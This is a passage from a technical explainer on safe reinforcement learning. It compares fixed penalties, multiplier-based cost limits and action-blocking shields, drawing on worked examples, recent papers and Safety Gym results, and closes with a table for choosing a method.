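The penalty λ can still end up at a poor value. In the earlier two-route example, it had to exceed 580 before the agent would take a detour around a 1% risk. An agent that always takes the short route averages 0.01 violations per episode, so with η at 0.5, each update adds only 0.005 to λ. At that rate, λ would take 116,000 updates to rise from zero to 580.

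Early in training, λ can instead grow too large. If an inexperienced agent falls in every episode, λ rises by 0.5 per update and passes 140 after about 280 updates. In the two-route example, a penalty above 140 made the agent give up when the short route had a 10% risk and the detour was closed. With d at 0, λ cannot come back down after the agent has learned to jump more safely. The designer therefore still has to choose η carefully, and may need to cap λ or start increasing it only after the agent has learned the basics.

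### Penalising only the excess

A fixed penalty can produce the 30% policy if it applies only to the amount by which average violations exceed the limit. In the example, this means subtracting K × max(0, p − 0.3) from the average reward. Each percentage point of risk above 30% then adds 0.1 points of reward and K/100 points of penalty, so 30% is the best choice for any K above 10. Ramirez and colleagues exclude methods of this kind from their criticism.

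The excess is an average over many episodes, so the program can't subtract it from the reward when a fall happens. The learning algorithm has to estimate the expected number of violations and include the excess in its policy updates, so changing the reward function is not enough.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach with PPO. They also give the agent a small incentive for staying below the limit, which levels off so that the agent doesn't become too cautious to reach its goal. They report a better balance of return and safety than multiplier methods, CPO and several others. According to one of their theorems, any sufficiently large penalty factor gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

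That theorem looks too strong, because the incentive can make the agent more cautious than the limit requires. In the 30% example, with a penalty factor of 20 and an incentive that levels off at 0.1 before being multiplied by that factor, the best policy takes the risk only about 23% of the time. A second theorem in the same work does allow for some loss of return.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty before the agent's expected cost, J_c, reaches the limit, d. The penalty's main term is −(1/τ) log(d − J_c), which rises steeply as J_c approaches d. Under this term alone, with τ = 20, the best policy in the 30% example would take the risk 29.5% of the time, leaving a safety margin of half a percentage point. A larger τ reduces this margin.

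### The argument for cost limits

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that researchers adopt cost limits as the standard way to state safety requirements. They saw two problems with a fixed penalty. The designer can't tell which penalty will produce the desired level of safety without first running the algorithm, and a penalty that leads to a safe final policy may still allow many violations during training.

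*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark, uses a self-driving car to illustrate the first problem. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, a fixed fine may leave reckless driving profitable. With a cost limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

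This is a good argument when the designer knows the acceptable rate but not the risks and rewards in the game. It is weaker when the designer knows how bad a fall is compared with a delay but has no rate in mind. The second problem also affects multipliers, because λ usually starts low and rises only after the agent has violated the constraint.

Safety Gym's main suite has 18 environments in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO without any safety term, the same two algorithms with a multiplier, and CPO, which calculates a new penalty from scratch at each update. CPO performed worse than the multiplier methods, although an earlier study had found the reverse. None of these baselines used a fixed penalty for violations, so the results don't show that a cost limit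 works better than a well-chosen penalty.

Ray and colleagues also answer the objection that a designer can make mistakes in a cost function just as in a reward. They expect safety rules to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. A test for pits still works if the designer changes the goal of the game, although a cost limit can't help with a pit that the test misses.

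Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties are hard to tune. In one experiment, they wanted a neural network to use no more than half of its weights. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, while earlier work had shown that a constrained method could meet this limit in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the penalties they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the multiplier did so for values of η that differed by orders of magnitude. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where noisy estimates of J_c make a multiplier harder to control.

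The last argument for an explicit limit is accountability. If a team states a limit of 0.3 falls per episode, anyone can check whether the agent meets it, and raising the limit to 0.5 is a visible change. Lowering a penalty from 15 to 12 may have the same effect but looks like ordinary tuning. A team that uses a penalty can largely solve this problem by publishing a maximum accident rate and testing the finished agent against it.

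Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences the designer is willing to trade against performance. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that an agent that stayed within the limit in training may exceed it in new situations. No direct reply to their paper seems to have been published.

### What recent comparisons found

Large penalties have worked well in some tests with a cost limit of zero. In the experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues described earlier, agents committed fewer violations with a penalty than with CPO or a multiplier.

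*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) suggests two reasons why constrained methods perform poorly with a limit of zero. Multiplier methods tend to become either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task, depending on the size of the multiplier. CPO ignores the reward when the agent exceeds the limit and makes the change that reduces violations fastest.

Their example has a start state and a second state that contains the reward. In the second state, one action causes a violation and another is safe. The best policy is to enter the second state and choose the safe action. But an agent that still sometimes chooses the unsafe action can reduce its violations by entering that state less often, and under CPO it never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start. In a game, an agent might similarly stop approaching a bridge instead of learning to cross it.

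Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in violations. The agent can use the rest of the update to improve its reward, so it can still learn the crossing. They prove that an idealised version eventually reaches zero violations and the highest reward available without violations, if zero violations are possible. They assume training happens in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

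Simsir and colleagues tested where to apply the penalty. Their agent uses a diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise in steps. A separate network predicts how soon the next violation will come. A violation certain to happen in k steps gets a danger score of γ_c^k, where γ_c is a discount factor for safety. If γ_c is 0.9, for example, a violation ten steps ahead scores 0.35. The agent's reward falls in proportion to this score and to a multiplier, which increases when the agent's average cost exceeds 25 per episode.

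They compared this with applying a multiplier penalty directly when the agent ranks its candidate actions.

| Task | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the action ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a goal | Higher return, closer to the cost limit | Return fell sharply, then partly recovered |
| Robot moving in a circle | Higher return, closer to the cost limit | Return fell and stayed low |
| Running robot | Lower cost | Higher return, near the cost limit |

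The first two results support putting a penalty in the reward, but the size of that penalty still adjusted during training, so they aren't evidence for a fixed one. When the researchers penalised only the violations, without the danger score, the car earned a higher return but consistently exceeded the cost limit. An early warning therefore helped on that task even with an adjustable penalty.

### Looking ahead before acting

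A shield stops a bad action at the moment the agent chooses it, provided it can detect the danger in time, whereas penalties and cost limits only influence what the agent learns.

Giacobbe and colleagues built one for the trained Atari agents in their audit. It uses the emulator to test the agent's plan before each move:

1. Save the game and let the agent play a fixed number of steps ahead, with the safety test running.
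2. If the test finds no violation, let the agent carry out its first action in the real game.
3. If it finds one, return to the saved position and search for other sequences of actions. Of the actions that begin at least one safe sequence, choose the one that the agent values most.
4. If no safe sequence exists, let the agent's original choice go ahead.

Suppose an agent at the edge of a pit values walking forward at 8, jumping at 6 and stopping at 3. Walking forward leads to a fall, and so does every sequence that begins with a jump. A safe sequence begins with stopping, so the shield makes the agent stop.

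Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield with a five-step look-ahead to a deep Q-network agent and an IQN agent. With no further training, both agents satisfied every shallow property, including the one about overheating the gun in Assault. But the deep Q-network still had no safe runs on the 26 properties it had violated in every run of the audit, and neither did IQN on its 21. The shield worked best on simple hazards and on properties that the agents already satisfied in most runs.

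Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible action sequences by 18. Five steps allow almost 1.9 million (18⁵), and six allow about 34 million. The search is usually much shorter, because the agent's own plan is often safe and the shield tries other sequences only when it isn't. But checking the Bowling property about missing all the pins would require looking hundreds of frames ahead, which is not practical.

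The result also depends on which states the designer labels unsafe. If a fall lasts ten decisions and the test triggers only when the character loses a life, a five-step shield won't detect the danger until the character is already falling. If the test triggers at the start of the fall, the shield can stop the character at the edge.

Randomness also makes shielding harder. Giacobbe and colleagues' games were deterministic once play began, so the shield's predictions were exact. With sticky actions, the real game may repeat an action that the simulated game did not. A shield would then have to simulate each plan several times or keep the character further from the edge.

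While the agent is playing, the shield needs the safety test, an emulator it can rewind, and time to search. A penalty needs the safety test only during training, and the finished agent runs on its own. The designer can add a penalty to an existing training program without a new algorithm, and it works in games that can't be saved or simulated.

### Shields without an emulator

A shield can use a model of the hazards instead of an emulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one that works from images. An object detector locates the agent and the hazards, and a formally checked model of their movement identifies the safe actions. If the agent chooses an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. The researchers compared PPO agents with and without the shield on four small tasks.

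| Task | Unsafe actions in training, without shield | With shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the first task, the agent gained 1 point for each X and lost 1 for each O, so the reward already included a penalty. The agent without the shield earned just as much reward as the shielded one but took 7,500 unsafe actions in training. A designer who can't accept those actions needs something stronger than a penalty, even if the final policy is good. The shield's guarantee holds only if the detector's errors stay within a known margin, the model of the hazards is correct, and the agent always has at least one safe action.

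*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield can also be learned. It trains one network to predict the worst future violation that would follow each action, and another to make the smallest correction that avoids it. Once trained, the system needs no emulator or model, but it learns from unsafe experience and has no formal guarantee because the networks can make errors.

They compared the learned shield with a fixed penalty, a multiplier and a method that alternates between improving reward and reducing violations. In a simple task, an object moving along a line has to stay within 1 metre of the centre, although the reward draws it towards points 2 metres away. The shield kept the object within bounds from every starting point where this was possible, and earned almost as much reward as the mathematically best controller. The multiplier's results varied widely between training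 runs. When the object started too fast to stop in time, a fixed penalty with a weight of 100 limited the worst violation as well as the shield did.

In a Safety Gym task where a car drives in a circle, only the learned shield avoided all violations. The researchers then tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. The share of safe episodes rose from 80.37% without the shield to 99.95% with it, and the robot kept 97% of its return. The researchers left the fixed penalty and the multiplier out of the humanoid results, citing poor performance.

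Penalty size still matters inside this shield, because the correcting network trains with a penalty on predicted violations. In the task on the line, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Halving it reduced the share only to 99.99%.

Training the agent with the shield in place also helps. On the car task, an agent trained this way earned a return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for an agent that received the shield's corrections only after training and so had not learned to work with them.

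### Choosing a method

A fixed penalty is a reasonable first choice when falls during training do no harm and the designer can test the finished agent thoroughly. If the agent then falls too often, the designer should first check for undetected falls, clipped rewards and forgetting, because a cost limit won't fix any of those. A multiplier is better when the requirement is a specific accident rate. When even one violation is unacceptable, the designer needs a shield or another way to block unsafe actions, and can still add a penalty so that the agent learns to rely less on that safeguard.

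| Violations during training | Violations afterwards | Available knowledge of the game | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable if the gain is large enough | A test for unsafe states | Fixed penalty |
| Acceptable | Acceptable up to a stated rate | A test for unsafe states | Cost limit with a multiplier |
| Acceptable | As close to zero as possible | A test for unsafe states | Large penalty, then a learned shield if violations continue |
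| Acceptable | Unacceptable | An emulator that can be saved and rewound during play | Penalty in training, with a look-ahead shield in training and use |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | A reliable model of the hazards, or an emulator that can be rewound | Shield from the first step of training |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Only a test for unsafe states | Train in a simulator first, or have a person block dangerous actions |
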